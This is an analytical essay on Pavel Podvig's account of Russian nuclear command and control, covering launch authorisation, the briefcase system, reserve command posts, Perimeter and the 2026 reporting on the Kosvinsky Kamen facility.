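# Pavel Podvig on the Command and Control of Russian Nuclear Forces

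## What are the parts of the system, and how does Podvig know about them?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures, command posts and links through which a state authorises, orders or holds back the use of its nuclear weapons. Russia publishes very little about its NC3, and one of the fullest outside accounts comes from Pavel Podvig, whom the European Leadership Network's profile *Pavel Podvig* describes as an independent analyst based in Geneva. He trained as a physicist in Moscow and later took a doctorate in political science. According to his CV, he has since 1995 directed the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, which maintains the website RussianForces.org. He is also a senior researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and works with Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security. He led the Moscow project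 that produced the reference book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, published in Russian in 1998 and in English in 2001.

### The parts and their names

A warning starts with satellites and radars, which send data to the command centre of the early-warning system. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, says the first version of the system became operational in August 1970, with two radars, near Murmansk and Riga, and a command post near Moscow. The centre grades what the sensors detect, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). When the evidence is strong enough, a formal warning called the missile attack signal goes to the air defence command post and to the central command post of the General Staff, the body that runs the armed forces.

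Duty officers at the central command post assess the alarm and connect the country's leaders. If the leaders decide to use nuclear weapons, the post issues the launch order. Senior officers also have a display called Krokus. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the chapter on command in the 2001 book, Krokus shows the scale of the suspected attack and where the warheads would probably land. It helps officers judge whether a warning is credible, but the chapter gives it no role in authorising anything.

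Some of these parts have moved since 2001. In December 2014 Russia opened a National Defence Command and Control Centre, which includes a separate centre for the strategic nuclear forces. Ryabikhin presents it as the successor to the headquarters from which the General Staff had run the forces for fifty years. Podvig still refers to the General Staff's command centre, and neither account makes clear how much changed apart from the building and the name.

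Three people are believed to take part in a nuclear decision: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each has a Cheget, the portable terminal better known as the nuclear briefcase, which officers carry and operate for them. The best evidence on how this worked in Soviet times comes from the investigation of the failed coup of August 1991, when prosecutors questioned the officers who had been with Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea. Tsypkin (2004) translated their testimony in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*. Nine officers had accompanied Gorbachev on holiday. They stood 24-hour watches in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from his house, with two operators and a signals specialist on each watch. Their commander in Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, testified that the system had terminals for the same three office-holders, connected through the central command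 post.

The officers who do this work today belong to a unit called Service "K". The Dossier Center, an investigative outlet, used leaked databases, duty rosters and the officers' own social media to identify 53 people linked to the unit. Russian Life's *Who Guards Russia's Nuclear Button?* (2025) summarises the findings. At least two officers are always present, one with the main briefcase and one with a spare, so the usual phrase "three briefcases" refers to the number of users, not of briefcases. A shift typically lasts two days, and the same officer may accompany the president one week and the defence minister another.

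Below the General Staff, each part of the strategic forces has its own command posts. The Strategic Rocket Forces command the land-based missiles from a bunker 30 metres underground at Vlasikha, outside Moscow. According to Ryabikhin, four identical shifts take turns there, in constant contact with almost 6,000 officers on duty at missile posts. The Northern and Pacific fleets have command centres for the submarines, and long-range aviation has one for the bombers. Orders to submarines and aircraft also pass through relay stations, some of them mobile. In case the ordinary posts and links fail, there are reserve command posts and a backup communication system called Perimeter, which broadcasts the launch order from rockets in flight.

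Sources differ on what the names refer to. Tsypkin quotes definitions by Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet missile officer. In these, Cheget connects to Kavkaz, which lets senior officials talk to each other while they decide, and Kavkaz connects to Kazbek, which includes everyone involved in commanding the strategic forces. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes Kazbek as the communications system with terminals in the three leaders' offices, roughly the job Yarynich divides between Kavkaz and Cheget. *Strategic Command and Control*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes Kavkaz as a network of cables, radio signals, satellites and relays at the center of the system. In a later FAS article, *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?*, the president sends decisions through Kazbek by means of Kavkaz.

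These accounts probably describe the same equipment but divide it up differently. Yarynich's usage is the clearest and fits Podvig's recent writing, so it is the one to keep. In his usage, Kazbek is the whole automated command system, Kavkaz is the secure network for the leaders' conference call, and Cheget is the terminal a leader uses to join that call and send an authorisation.

### From storage depots to an automated system

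The Soviet Union had no such system at first, and for some years it hardly needed one. It stored its first nuclear weapons as components that specialised crews had to assemble before use, so central control was largely a side effect of how difficult the weapons were to use. According to Podvig, the nuclear industry, not the military, stored, assembled and delivered the weapons during the first decade. Releasing them to the troops apparently took a joint decision by political and military leaders.

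In 1958 the Soviet government gave custody of its nuclear weapons to a new military body, the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, which still handles Russia's nuclear weapons. The weapons stayed in storage. Early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads, and Podvig finds no indication that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons. If an order had come, the directorate's staff would have taken warheads out of the depots, moved them to an agreed point and fitted them to missiles or loaded them onto aircraft. The navy was an exception from the late 1950s, because a ship's crew took custody of its nuclear torpedoes and missiles when the weapons were loaded aboard.

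Orders in this period travelled down the normal chain of command by cable or radio. They carried authorisation codes, which the receiving unit compared with codes the General Staff had distributed beforehand. The weapons had no built-in locks to block their use until someone entered the right code. Locks of this kind, which Americans call permissive action links, came much later.

Silo-based missiles changed this arrangement in the second half of the 1960s. They had to be ready to launch at short notice, so their warheads could no longer stay in depots. Specialist units installed each warhead once the missile was in its silo, then handed the armed missile to its crew. The Soviet Union lost a strong safeguard, the distance between warhead and missile, before it had built a dedicated command system to replace it. Launch orders still went out over the military's general-purpose communications.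 Podvig writes that Soviet planners gave command procedures little attention in the 1960s. They assumed that a crisis would leave enough time to ready the forces, pass orders and, if necessary, delegate the authority to launch.

That changed after a government commission, set up to settle a dispute between rival missile designers, recommended a strategy of absorbing an attack and then retaliating. This strategy works only if orders can still get through after the attack, so in the 1970s the Soviet Union built an automated command system. Its designers also took up questions that nobody had studied systematically before, such as how many people should take part in a decision. Their safety target was that an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They relied on the command links for safety instead of physical distance. According to Podvig,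 the forces cannot carry out a launch order in normal peacetime conditions until the leaders send a separate authorisation, the preliminary command, which connects the links.

Cheget came into use in the 1980s. Russian Defense Policy's *Kavkaz, Perimeter, and 'Dead Hand'* summarised a history of the briefcase that Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, gave in a Russian newspaper. Timoshenko said it was developed in the 1970s in response to the short flight times of American missiles, and that it first accompanied Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country in 1984 and 1985. The two dates are compatible if the briefcase was designed in the 1970s and entered service in the 1980s. The blog noted that Timoshenko probably had some first-hand experience, but that the newspaper did not mention any.

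### Where the account comes from

Podvig's career has been civilian and academic, so he depends on what insiders wrote down or were willing to tell him. His earliest account is in the 2001 book, although Igor Sutyagin, a Russian arms researcher, wrote most of its description of command and control. Sutyagin drew mainly on Bruce Blair and Yarynich. Blair was an American specialist and former missile launch officer whose 1995 book was, according to the notes, the most complete description in the open literature. Yarynich had published on the subject in Moscow in 1994. The note that lists these sources begins with a warning that there is "almost no information about the Russian command and control system". The description is hedged accordingly, with "probably" and "apparently" used for many of the most important points, including how a satellite warning is confirmed and which kinds of detector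 would register a nuclear explosion.

Podvig's 2025 paper also cites Yarynich's 2003 book for the authorisation codes, the preliminary command, the membership of the leaders' call, the need to confirm an attack and the conditions under which a reserve command post may act. (Podvig uses "preliminary command" for two steps that Yarynich kept separate.) Tsypkin takes his definitions from the same book, so where he and Podvig agree, they may both only be repeating Yarynich. Russian Life's summary doesn't independently confirm the launch sequence either, since its version follows the 2001 chapter almost step for step, and the Dossier Center's new material is about the officers.

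Podvig added a witness of his own, Gennady Khromov, who had worked since the 1960s with the Military-Industrial Commission, the body that supervised Soviet defence industry. The two talked many times before Khromov died in 2007. The asteroid comparison comes from an October 2002 interview with him, as does the statement that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to answer a single missile or even a single explosion. Khromov also annotated a copy of the book's Russian edition and corrected its terms for the different kinds of nuclear strike, which came largely from American debates. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* presents launch on warning as the main Soviet option, but as a result of the correction Podvig now holds that the Soviet Union considered that option and rejected it. The 2001 book and his later work therefore shouldn't be read as one continuous account.

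The other addition is a collection of technical journals and copies of official papers kept by Vitalii Kataev, a rocket designer by training who advised the Communist Party's secretary for defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The collection is now at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009) quotes David Hoffman, the journalist who arranged for half of it to leave Russia, as saying that the documents "aren't comprehensive or systematic" and that some are fragments or drafts. Podvig recalls nothing in them that contradicts what Khromov told him. That is a useful check on Khromov's honesty and memory, but a weaker one on operating procedure, because Kataev and Khromov both saw the system from the side of the people who commissioned weapons and argued over programmes. Neither worked in the General Staff, whose officers would have had to run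 the system.

In their 1991 testimony, however, Boldyrev and the briefcase officers were describing their daily work to prosecutors, and nothing suggests that they got this information from Blair or Yarynich. Their evidence makes the three terminals and the link through the central command post among the best-supported facts in the description.

### From the Soviet design to the present

Most of these sources describe the Soviet Union. Podvig infers from them how the Russian system works today, and the rest of his account depends on that inference. He argues that Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough to give leaders time for a considered decision, because the country had no forward-based radars, and that satellites did not change the timing much. Soviet designers also wanted forces meant for retaliation, so they built a system that let leaders put off the irreversible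 decision. Russia has the same geography and, in Podvig's view, much the same needs. He concludes that the key factors have not changed, "suggesting that the basic operations of the command and control remained the same".

This gives a good reason to expect continuity, but nobody outside has observed it. The Soviet record also shows that procedure can change even when geography doesn't. In the early 1980s Moscow began adapting its forces to fire while an attack was still under way, whereas earlier plans had them wait until it was over. Podvig could fairly answer that this kept the central principle of waiting for nuclear explosions before launching. Still, such constraints limit the choice of procedure without determining it, and he allows that today's procedure may differ in some respects from the Soviet one.

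The equipment has changed, though not necessarily the rules for using it. Ryabikhin reports that a fourth generation of the automated system arrived with the Yars missile, and that parts of a fifth, able to send orders directly to launchers, were due after 2016. In September 2026, news organisations reported that Russia had upgraded a command facility inside the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen, and many commentators took this as the revival of a dormant system. Podvig (2026) replied in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that nothing in the evidence pointed to a change in the basic principles, and that "by all indications" Russia still uses the Soviet approach. The Dossier Center had found a detailed chronology of the site on a photographed poster, but a building history is evidence of spending on a command post and gives little information about the instructions given to the people inside.

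The 1991 testimony and the Dossier Center's documents allow one direct comparison of Soviet and Russian practice. They come from unrelated sources more than thirty years apart, but both show the holders of the same three offices with terminals, accompanied by small teams of career officers on rotating watches. This agreement supports Podvig's inference on this point. No comparable pair of sources exists for what happens after a leader's decision reaches the central command post.

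## How would a launch be authorised, and could the president order it alone?

The two fullest published accounts of the launch procedure are the 2001 chapter, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, and Podvig's 2025 paper on false alarms. They give roughly the same order of steps but differ over who has to take some of them. This difference is a large part of why it is hard to establish whether the president could order a launch alone.

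### A surprise attack

Soviet designers built the system to cope with a US missile attack that came without a crisis beforehand, although according to the chapter such an attack was very improbable even in the worst years of the Cold War.

Satellites would detect the launches first. Officers at the air defence command post and the central command post would compare the satellite alarm with the satellite images and any other information they had, and would probably have to confirm it before it went any higher. If they judged it false, the process would normally end there. If the satellites detected enough launches, however, the alarm might go to the top automatically, with the officers' assessment following.

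If the alarm were confirmed, the duty officer at the central command post would open the Kavkaz call to the three leaders. They would have at most a few minutes to decide whether to give the preliminary command, which makes a launch physically possible but doesn't order one.

According to the chapter, the Soviet system did not let the country's leader issue the launch order until the early-warning system had sent the missile attack signal. A satellite alarm alone could bring the leaders into a call, but the signal required radars to detect and track the missiles that the satellites had reported. Because the satellites did not cover every possible launch area, the radars could also produce the signal by themselves, perhaps with stricter criteria and longer tracking.

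According to Podvig, after the preliminary command the central command post would look for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Russian territory, before the leaders gave the launch order. The leaders could also decide not to respond.

If they did respond, the president would choose the type of strike on the advice of the other two and send the decision to the central command post. Officers there would issue the launch order. It contains a unique code that proves it is genuine, a code for the chosen mode of operation, and the codes that release the weapons. The order goes down the chain of command and over many backup channels to the missile launchers, and through relay stations to submarines and bombers. In a surprise attack the bombers would probably have nothing to fire, because Russia appears to keep their weapons in storage.

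### What the preliminary command unlocks

According to the chapter, the General Staff "probably" could not issue a launch order without the preliminary command. Podvig writes more firmly that the combat systems would be physically incapable of executing one. Once the preliminary command has connected the links, the duty crews work to ensure that a later launch order gets through. The command also authorises at least one reserve command post to act if the leadership is lost. In a crisis, the General Staff can probably raise the readiness of the forces and command centres on its own, but it cannot issue the preliminary command without the leaders.

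Podvig argues that the threshold for giving the command is "not prohibitively high", because the command is not a launch order. This makes sense because leaders facing an alarm they can't yet verify can do something useful without committing themselves to nuclear war, so they are under less pressure to take the irreversible step of ordering a launch.

However, a low threshold would lead the leaders to connect the links early, when their information was at its worst. They would be giving up the strongest physical safeguard in the system, since disconnected links prevent a launch whatever anyone believes or wants. Safety would then depend on the remaining conditions for a launch order and on the judgement of the people who apply them.

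The term "preliminary command" also causes some confusion, because Yarynich used it for an order that raises the alert level of all systems in a crisis. In the mid-1970s a technical fault generated such an order and sent it to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. One division put its unit on alert, but the other centres recognised the mistake and did not follow the order. So officers did ask whether an order made sense, at least when it arrived unexpectedly in peacetime. That is reassuring about equipment faults, but it is weak evidence of how officers would treat a properly coded order from the president during a war.

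### The February 2022 order

On 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion of Ukraine began, Putin gave a readiness order on television, telling the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to put the deterrence forces into "a special mode of combat service", as DW's *Putin puts nuclear 'deterrence' forces on alert* (2022) translated it. Good Authority pointed out that the phrase matched none of Russia's known alert levels. The United States and its allies saw no major change in the deployment of Russian nuclear forces.

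Podvig first thought that the order concerned the command system. In Defense One's *What Just Happened With Putin’s Nuclear Forces?* (2022), he called this his "best guess" and said he was not certain of it. In Ní Chúláin's *Will the war in Ukraine go nuclear?* (2022), he compared the peacetime system to a button that "is not connected to anything". On this reading, Putin had connected the button, which would raise the forces' readiness without necessarily moving any weapons. Podvig said he would consider it "fairly serious" if Russia sent submarines to sea, dispersed its mobile missiles or loaded weapons onto aircraft, but that things had not reached that point.

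The next day the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, reported that duty shifts at the control units of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the Northern and Pacific fleets and long-range aviation had begun working with reinforced staff, according to The Express Tribune's *Russia's nuclear triad put on high alert* (2022). Podvig gave both readings in Connecticut Public's *As Russia's Ukraine war intensifies, some warn nuclear escalation is possible* (2022), and said of the second that perhaps "they just added a few more people to the crews". He told The Irish Times, in *Putin puts world on alert with high-stakes nuclear posturing*, that the directive seemed designed more for political impact.

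The second reading has better support. Shoigu's list covers the command posts directly below the General Staff, which is where extra staff would go. The leaders would also send a real preliminary command over their secure terminals, and they would have no operational reason to announce it. The lack of visible movement doesn't rule out a preliminary command, because connecting the command links would not be visible in satellite images. But nothing Russia said or did shows that anyone gave one in February 2022.

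### A Russian first strike

The president might want to use strategic weapons first. Russian doctrine allowed for this when the 2001 book came out, for example after an attack on key parts of the early-warning or command systems.

A first strike would probably arise from a crisis, with the forces already on high alert. Mobile missiles would have left their bases, submarines would have put to sea, and crews would have loaded the bombers. The president would have gone to a command post and formally taken command of the armed forces, with the General Staff carrying out orders. Under these conditions, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the president can give the preliminary command without any signal from the early-warning system. The disconnected links that protect against an accident therefore do little to restrain a president who has decided to strike.

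In a first strike, the launch order would still require a missile attack signal, but the satellites and radars wouldn't produce one because no missiles would be coming. Someone at the central command post would have to generate the signal by hand. The chapter says that the president and the defence minister would both order this, and that the arrangement lets the military leadership stop a president from deciding on a first strike alone.

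From there the steps are the same as in a retaliatory strike. The central command post sends the order with its codes, and the missile, submarine and bomber crews carry it out. The wait for nuclear explosions can't apply to a strike that Russia begins. Podvig writes that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on early-warning data alone, so the wait seems to be a rule for leaders that the equipment does not enforce.

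In a false alarm, the officers at the central command post might pass on a wrong signal in good faith, but in a first strike they would knowingly be creating a false one. They work for the chief of the General Staff, so it's hard to see this happening if the chief openly opposed it, even though the chapter gives the chief no formal part in ordering the signal. This is an inference from the organisation chart, and no source describes the officers' instructions on this point.

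The evidence for this route is thin because it comes from the 2001 chapter, and Podvig's 2025 paper describes only retaliation. The designers could plausibly have wanted a second person involved in a first strike. It is unknown whether Russia has kept this mechanism.

### Does the second person have a veto?

Podvig considers it "almost certain" that in the Soviet period the General Secretary, who headed the Communist Party and in practice the country, did not have sole authority to order a launch. He says that the designers made sure of this, and that an impatient leader had no way to skip the preliminary command. Yarynich also stated that one person could not launch the weapons.

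Podvig is much less sure whether the president could order a launch alone. In a March 2022 thread on the question, he hedged his answer with "we don't know", "probably" and "it's complicated". He cited Yarynich's statement and the designers' aim of denying the General Secretary sole control. But he doubted that these still settle the question, partly because a president can replace a defence minister who refuses to go along.

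This doubt is serious because the Soviet rule worked within a collective leadership whose members could remove their leader, as they did with Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The same technical rule gives much less protection if one of the two people owes his job to the other. A president planning a first strike could also choose a compliant minister months ahead to avoid having to dismiss anyone during a crisis.

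The published accounts don't agree on the rule, either. In the 2001 chapter, only the president can give the preliminary command, and the minister and the chief of the General Staff make recommendations. In Podvig's 2025 paper, the participants in the call reach an agreement and then use their terminals to send it, which sounds like a joint act. He acknowledges in a note that there is "no reliable information" about who has to be on the call. Ven Bruusgaard (2022) writes in *Understanding Putin's Nuclear Decision-Making* that most reporting indicates that a launch order needs at least two of the three briefcases, including the president's, and the General Staff must then accept the order as valid.

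Who could block the president depends on which version is right. If any two of the three can authorise a launch, a president who meets resistance from the minister can turn to the chief of the General Staff. If the minister's consent is necessary, as in the 2001 chapter's account of a first strike, the president has to persuade or replace the minister. If the others only advise, they have no formal veto, and the launch depends on whether officers obey.

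Foreign Affairs' *The World's Most Dangerous Man* takes the bleakest view. It describes Putin's power over the arsenal as "unconstrained" because he has built a personalist regime in which he monopolises meaningful authority. It opens with the February 2022 meeting, at which Shoigu and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, looked surprised and uneasy as they received the order. Ven Bruusgaard instead takes the order's unfamiliar wording to suggest that the General Staff had not drafted it and had to work out how to respond. As far as anyone can tell, it responded by adding staff.

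Both readings are possible. Neither man objected on camera, which fits the idea of an unconstrained president. The modest result fits the idea that the General Staff has some room to interpret its orders, but it may also have been all Putin wanted. The two men had little reason to resist an order to reinforce shifts, so their reaction is a poor guide to how they would respond to an order to fire.

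Podvig concludes that the safeguards are stronger against a false alarm than against deliberate first use. The two examples mostly support this. In a false alarm, the radars find no missiles to track and no explosions follow, so the process lacks the evidence it needs to continue, even if every leader is convinced that the attack is real. In a first strike, the only remaining obstacles are people who would have to refuse, and they are all the president's subordinates.

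The gap may be smaller than this suggests, for two reasons. First, the protection against a false alarm also depends on people, because the leaders have to keep to the rule of waiting, and officers at the central command post can evidently produce a missile attack signal by hand. Second, a first strike lacks the time pressure of an incoming attack, so a minister or general could have hours or days, rather than five minutes, to stall, consult colleagues or leak the plan. Still, such resistance would be improvised, and nobody can say in advance whether it would happen. Podvig's conclusion seems right, although the size of the gap depends on a rule about the second person that no outsider has seen.

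### Shorter-range weapons

The Japan Times (2022) reported that Russian officials were urging Putin in the autumn of 2022 to use smaller nuclear weapons. These non-strategic weapons include bombs and the warheads of shorter-range missiles. Russia says it keeps all of them in centralised storage in peacetime, so physical distance is still a safeguard for them, as the disconnected command links are for the long-range missiles.

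Russia has twelve large national storage sites for nuclear weapons and about 35 smaller ones at or near military bases. The release procedure is still much like the early Soviet one. Troops of the 12th Main Directorate truck the weapons from storage to an agreed point.

The directorate's troops normally hand over bombs and air-launched missiles at a marked area of an airbase. They complete any final assembly there and keep custody until they load the weapon onto an aircraft that is ready to take off. The aircrew then takes over. For ground-launched missiles, the standard procedure appears to be for the troops to meet the missile crews away from the base and fit the warheads to the missiles before the crews load the missiles onto launchers.

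A president wanting to use one of these weapons would therefore need a second organisation to act, in addition to the unit that fires it. More people would know, and they would know earlier, but none of them would have a formal veto. A truck driver or a custody officer is even further from the decision than the defence minister, and would have a legitimate order to follow. The main gain is time and visibility. Podvig told The Japan Times that at a certain level of readiness Russia would move the weapons out of storage, "for days if necessary", and that satellites or other means would detect it.

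The amount of warning depends on where the weapons start. The newspaper wrote of about a dozen warehouses across Russia, which matches the number of national sites. The storage site at Kolosovka, in the Kaliningrad region, is more than 1,000 kilometres from the national site that supplies it, so a shipment would take time and be hard to hide. But Kolosovka can hold weapons for every nuclear-capable system in the region. At Soltsy, a bomber base, the storage compound is beside the airfield. If the weapons were already in a base-level site, the last stage would be a short drive, and the warning might be closer to hours than days.

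Taking the weapons out of storage also doesn't commit Russia to using them. The directorate's troops can probably keep them in the field for days, perhaps weeks, before having to return them to proper storage. Russia could therefore move some of them only as a signal, and a foreign government watching the trucks would have trouble in the first hours distinguishing the signal from preparations for a strike.

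## How would an order get through if the leadership were destroyed?

The Soviet command system left the decision to retaliate to a few people and one central command post. An attacker who destroyed them early could hope to prevent retaliation, no matter how many missiles survived. Soviet designers therefore duplicated the communication links, so that an order could still get through if some equipment was destroyed. They also built reserve command posts that could issue the order if nobody at the centre survived to do so.

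### Duplicate links and reserve posts

Cable and radio carry a launch order down the normal chain of command. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the backup channels use various devices and frequencies, so damage to one kind of equipment should leave others working. Satellites provide another route. Mobile relay stations, some of them airborne, are more likely to escape an attack than a fixed transmitter.

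In a crisis Russia could also deploy reserve command posts on aircraft and trains, and leaders with enough time could go to a hardened command station in the Moscow region. The Soviet Union also began building a very deep post for the General Staff inside Yamantau, a mountain in Bashkiria. The chapter called it "quite possible" that this post would order retaliation if the leaders were dead, but construction had apparently not finished by 1997. There is now much better evidence about a post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Podvig describes that post as only one of many.

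Mobile posts help most if there is time to deploy them. In a surprise attack, Russia would have to rely on whatever was already on duty, which is a good reason to have at least one bunker that can survive a direct hit.

### When could a reserve post order a launch?

The 2001 chapter gives three conditions:

- The post's equipment must confirm that it has lost contact with the supreme commander.
- A detection system, which apparently uses seismic and other sensors, must have registered nuclear explosions on national territory.
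- The supreme commander must have authorised this kind of retaliation in advance.

If all three hold, the post can launch the missiles with its own authorisation codes.

In the chapter, the central command post can also act under these conditions, so generals in Moscow could launch after losing contact with the president. Podvig's 2025 paper describes a stricter system, in which a reserve post has to establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone.

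Leaders control only the condition about advance authorisation, which they would probably give with the preliminary command. If the first warheads killed them before they gave that command, the reserve posts would have no authority to act and the launch links would still be disconnected. So on this description, the arrangement protects Russia against an attack that kills its leaders a few minutes after the first alarm, but not against one that comes without warning.

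Once leaders have given the preliminary command, killing them no longer prevents retaliation, so they have another reason not to rush the launch order.

It's unclear how many explosions would be enough, or how long contact with Moscow would have to be lost. The leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single explosion, but operators at a reserve post who have lost contact with them can't ask. Podvig writes that outsiders don't know how much autonomy those operators would have.

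### Perimeter

An order issued by a reserve post still has to reach the launchers, and the attack may have cut the cables and destroyed the command posts in between. Perimeter is one of the systems that can deliver the order. When its own command post receives the order, it launches rockets that carry transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly over the missile fields, they broadcast the launch order and the authorisation codes continuously for 20 to 50 minutes.

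The signal goes directly to individual silos, bypassing every intermediate level of command. Silo missiles that receive it can launch automatically, without any action by the crew at the regimental command post. The 2001 chapter said that submarines and bombers could probably also receive the signal, either directly or through relay stations. According to Podvig's 2026 description, later versions reach submarines, bombers and mobile missile regiments.

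The command rockets are modified ballistic missiles. Earlier versions of Perimeter used the MR UR-100 and the Pioneer, which NATO called the SS-17 and the SS-20. By the time the 2001 book came out, a version called Perimeter-RTs was in service with RT-2PM missiles, or SS-25s.

Someone higher up must still order a crewless launch, but it removes the last people who could refuse that order. The crewless launch has probably contributed to Perimeter's reputation as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself.

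### The proposals for automatic retaliation

Perimeter's designers originally intended it to work automatically. The supreme commander could activate it at the first signs of an attack, and if its command post received no order to stop within a set time, the command rockets would launch by themselves. This would let leaders respond to an uncertain alarm without committing themselves to retaliation. They could cancel if the alarm proved false, and retaliation would still follow if they were dead.

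Soviet planners rejected the automatic version because they might not be able to stop the process once it had begun. A broken link between living leaders and the Perimeter command post would have had the same effect as the leaders' deaths. The three conditions for a reserve post are safer in this respect because they require explosions as well as a loss of contact. According to the chapter, the Soviet Union by all indications never deployed the automatic version, and a person at the central command post or a reserve post has to order the rockets to launch.

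The idea came up again in the 1980s. In a 1985 internal document, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. The top leadership would have activated the system in a crisis and told the adversary. This warning was essential because a secret system can't deter anyone from trying to kill the leadership.

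Podvig takes the document as evidence that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the command system has never operated in this mode. The first conclusion seems right, because an official in Belyakov's position would hardly complain about the neglect of a system that was already running. The document can't fully support the second, because a complaint from 1985 isn't evidence of what happened afterwards.

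Podvig has consistently distinguished Perimeter from the Dead Hand, but he has described the wider arrangement in different ways. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) quotes his 2006 comments on the Belyakov document, in which he said that the Soviet Union had never built an automatic "doomsday machine" and that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. In 2026 he used "Dead Hand" to mean the general Soviet approach to command, in which leaders give the preliminary command early and a reserve post can order retaliation if they die. In this sense the Dead Hand exists, and Perimeter is one means of delivering the order.

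### Object 1335

The 2026 dispute was about the reserve post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, officially called Object 1335. In late September the Danish outlet Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center published a joint investigation based mainly on Russian procurement records. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) reports that its journalists collected more than two million documents from a public database during 2024. The Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, and the journalists got around this with scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

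The records leave little doubt that this was a very large construction project. From 2018 the defence ministry placed thousands of orders for the site, including orders for rock-drilling equipment, mine ventilation, earthquake-resistant air conditioning, and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination. According to The Insider, the investigators estimated the steel at about 20,000 tonnes, and purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. In 2020 alone, contractors used 361 kilometres of cable, 30 transformers and more than 5,400 light fittings. The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, with about 2.5 kilometres between the main and emergency exits. Satellite images show a new road and large heaps of excavated rock.

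Danwatch wrote that analysts had believed for decades that the site was dormant, and wrote in its headline that Russia had "reactivated" the system. Podvig replied on 29 September that Russia could not have reactivated something it had never deactivated. He accepted that there had been a significant upgrade but disagreed that it was a sign of paranoia in the Kremlin, because any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack. He also noted that the Dossier Center, whose story quoted him, had avoided the word "reactivation".

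BFM.ru's *The Times* (2026), a Russian report on the investigation, noted the newspaper's admission that nobody could confirm the exact purpose of individual parts of the site. It also reported that a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences considered foreign press accounts of the system mostly supposition. These are fair reasons for caution about what the chambers are for, but they do not affect the evidence that Russia built them.

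The best evidence on "reactivation" is the chronology on the poster that the Dossier Center found and Podvig published in translation. In the second half of the 1970s, Soviet engineers first proposed a post with "absolute" protection, meaning it could withstand a direct nuclear strike. Construction began in 1982. The engineers chose Kosvinsky Kamen because radio waves can pass through its rock, which let them put the transmitters deep inside the mountain. They installed experimental radio equipment there and ran about 150 transmission tests at distances of up to 5,000 kilometres.

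Work slowed sharply after the first phase of construction ended around 1990, but in February 2000 the site relayed the command for an actual launch of a Topol-M missile, presumably a test. In 2004 the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff made the site the basis of the General Staff's reserve channel. Installation of a combat control centre began in 2007. From 2011 the site's military unit was on duty to maintain the installed equipment, and in 2017 the unit went on combat duty.

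Podvig is right that this rules out a dormant system. But the chronology looks more like a project that took 35 years to reach combat duty than a fully working command post that Russia kept running. The radio links were in use by 2000 at the latest, the control centre came later, and the unit began combat duty only in 2017. The chronology ends that year, before the large purchases began, so it doesn't show whether the upgrade changed what the site does. Podvig's view that the site's function is the same depends on the lack of any sign of a change.

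The Insider cites a 2025 publication in which a Russian colonel named Andreyev wrote that the facility went on combat duty only in 2023, after years of trial operation. In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, had written that work was under way at the site to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. The military unit may have started in 2017 and the upgraded equipment in 2023, which would fit the timing of the purchases, but this is a guess. Andreyev's mention of years of trial operation is also hard to reconcile with Khalin's account if both officers meant the same equipment.

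Khalin's article also connects the site directly with Perimeter. This is compatible with Podvig's distinction between the two, because a reserve post that can order the command rockets to launch needs equipment to send that order.

### Can the site work automatically?

Khalin took part in the upgrade of the site after 2005, so his statements about the equipment deserve some weight. According to The Insider, he wrote in 2026 that the facility had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". Podvig quotes him as saying that it can work in both "automated" and "automatic" mode. In an automated system, machines process and transmit information but a person still operates it, while an automatic system needs no operator. Khalin's statements describe what the equipment can do and are not evidence that Russia's leaders have ever told the unit to use the automatic mode.

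Podvig replies that this capability is not entirely new, because it existed in the 1980s. This is the weakest part of his response. The 2001 chapter says that Perimeter was apparently never deployed in its automatic form, Podvig wrote in 2006 that the Soviet Union never built the automatic system, and Belyakov was complaining that a proposal to create one had been neglected. Podvig may only mean that automatic operation was possible in principle, since the conditions for a launch were already defined and a machine could check them. If so, Khalin could still be describing something new, namely equipment that Russia has actually installed.

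Podvig also replies that an automatic mode at a reserve post would make little difference. The post can act only after the leaders have given their authorisation, contact with them has been lost and sensors have registered nuclear explosions. He imagines an operator inside the mountain who sees a red light and turns a key, and asks whether it would really matter if the signal went straight to the launch circuit instead.

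Podvig is more worried about the beginning of the process, when people assess the early-warning data and decide whether to give the preliminary command. These steps are already automated, in that they depend on machines, and he thinks making them automatic could be a real problem. He also doubts that a human presence is enough by itself, because if the people involved act automatically, "it may not matter if they are in the loop".

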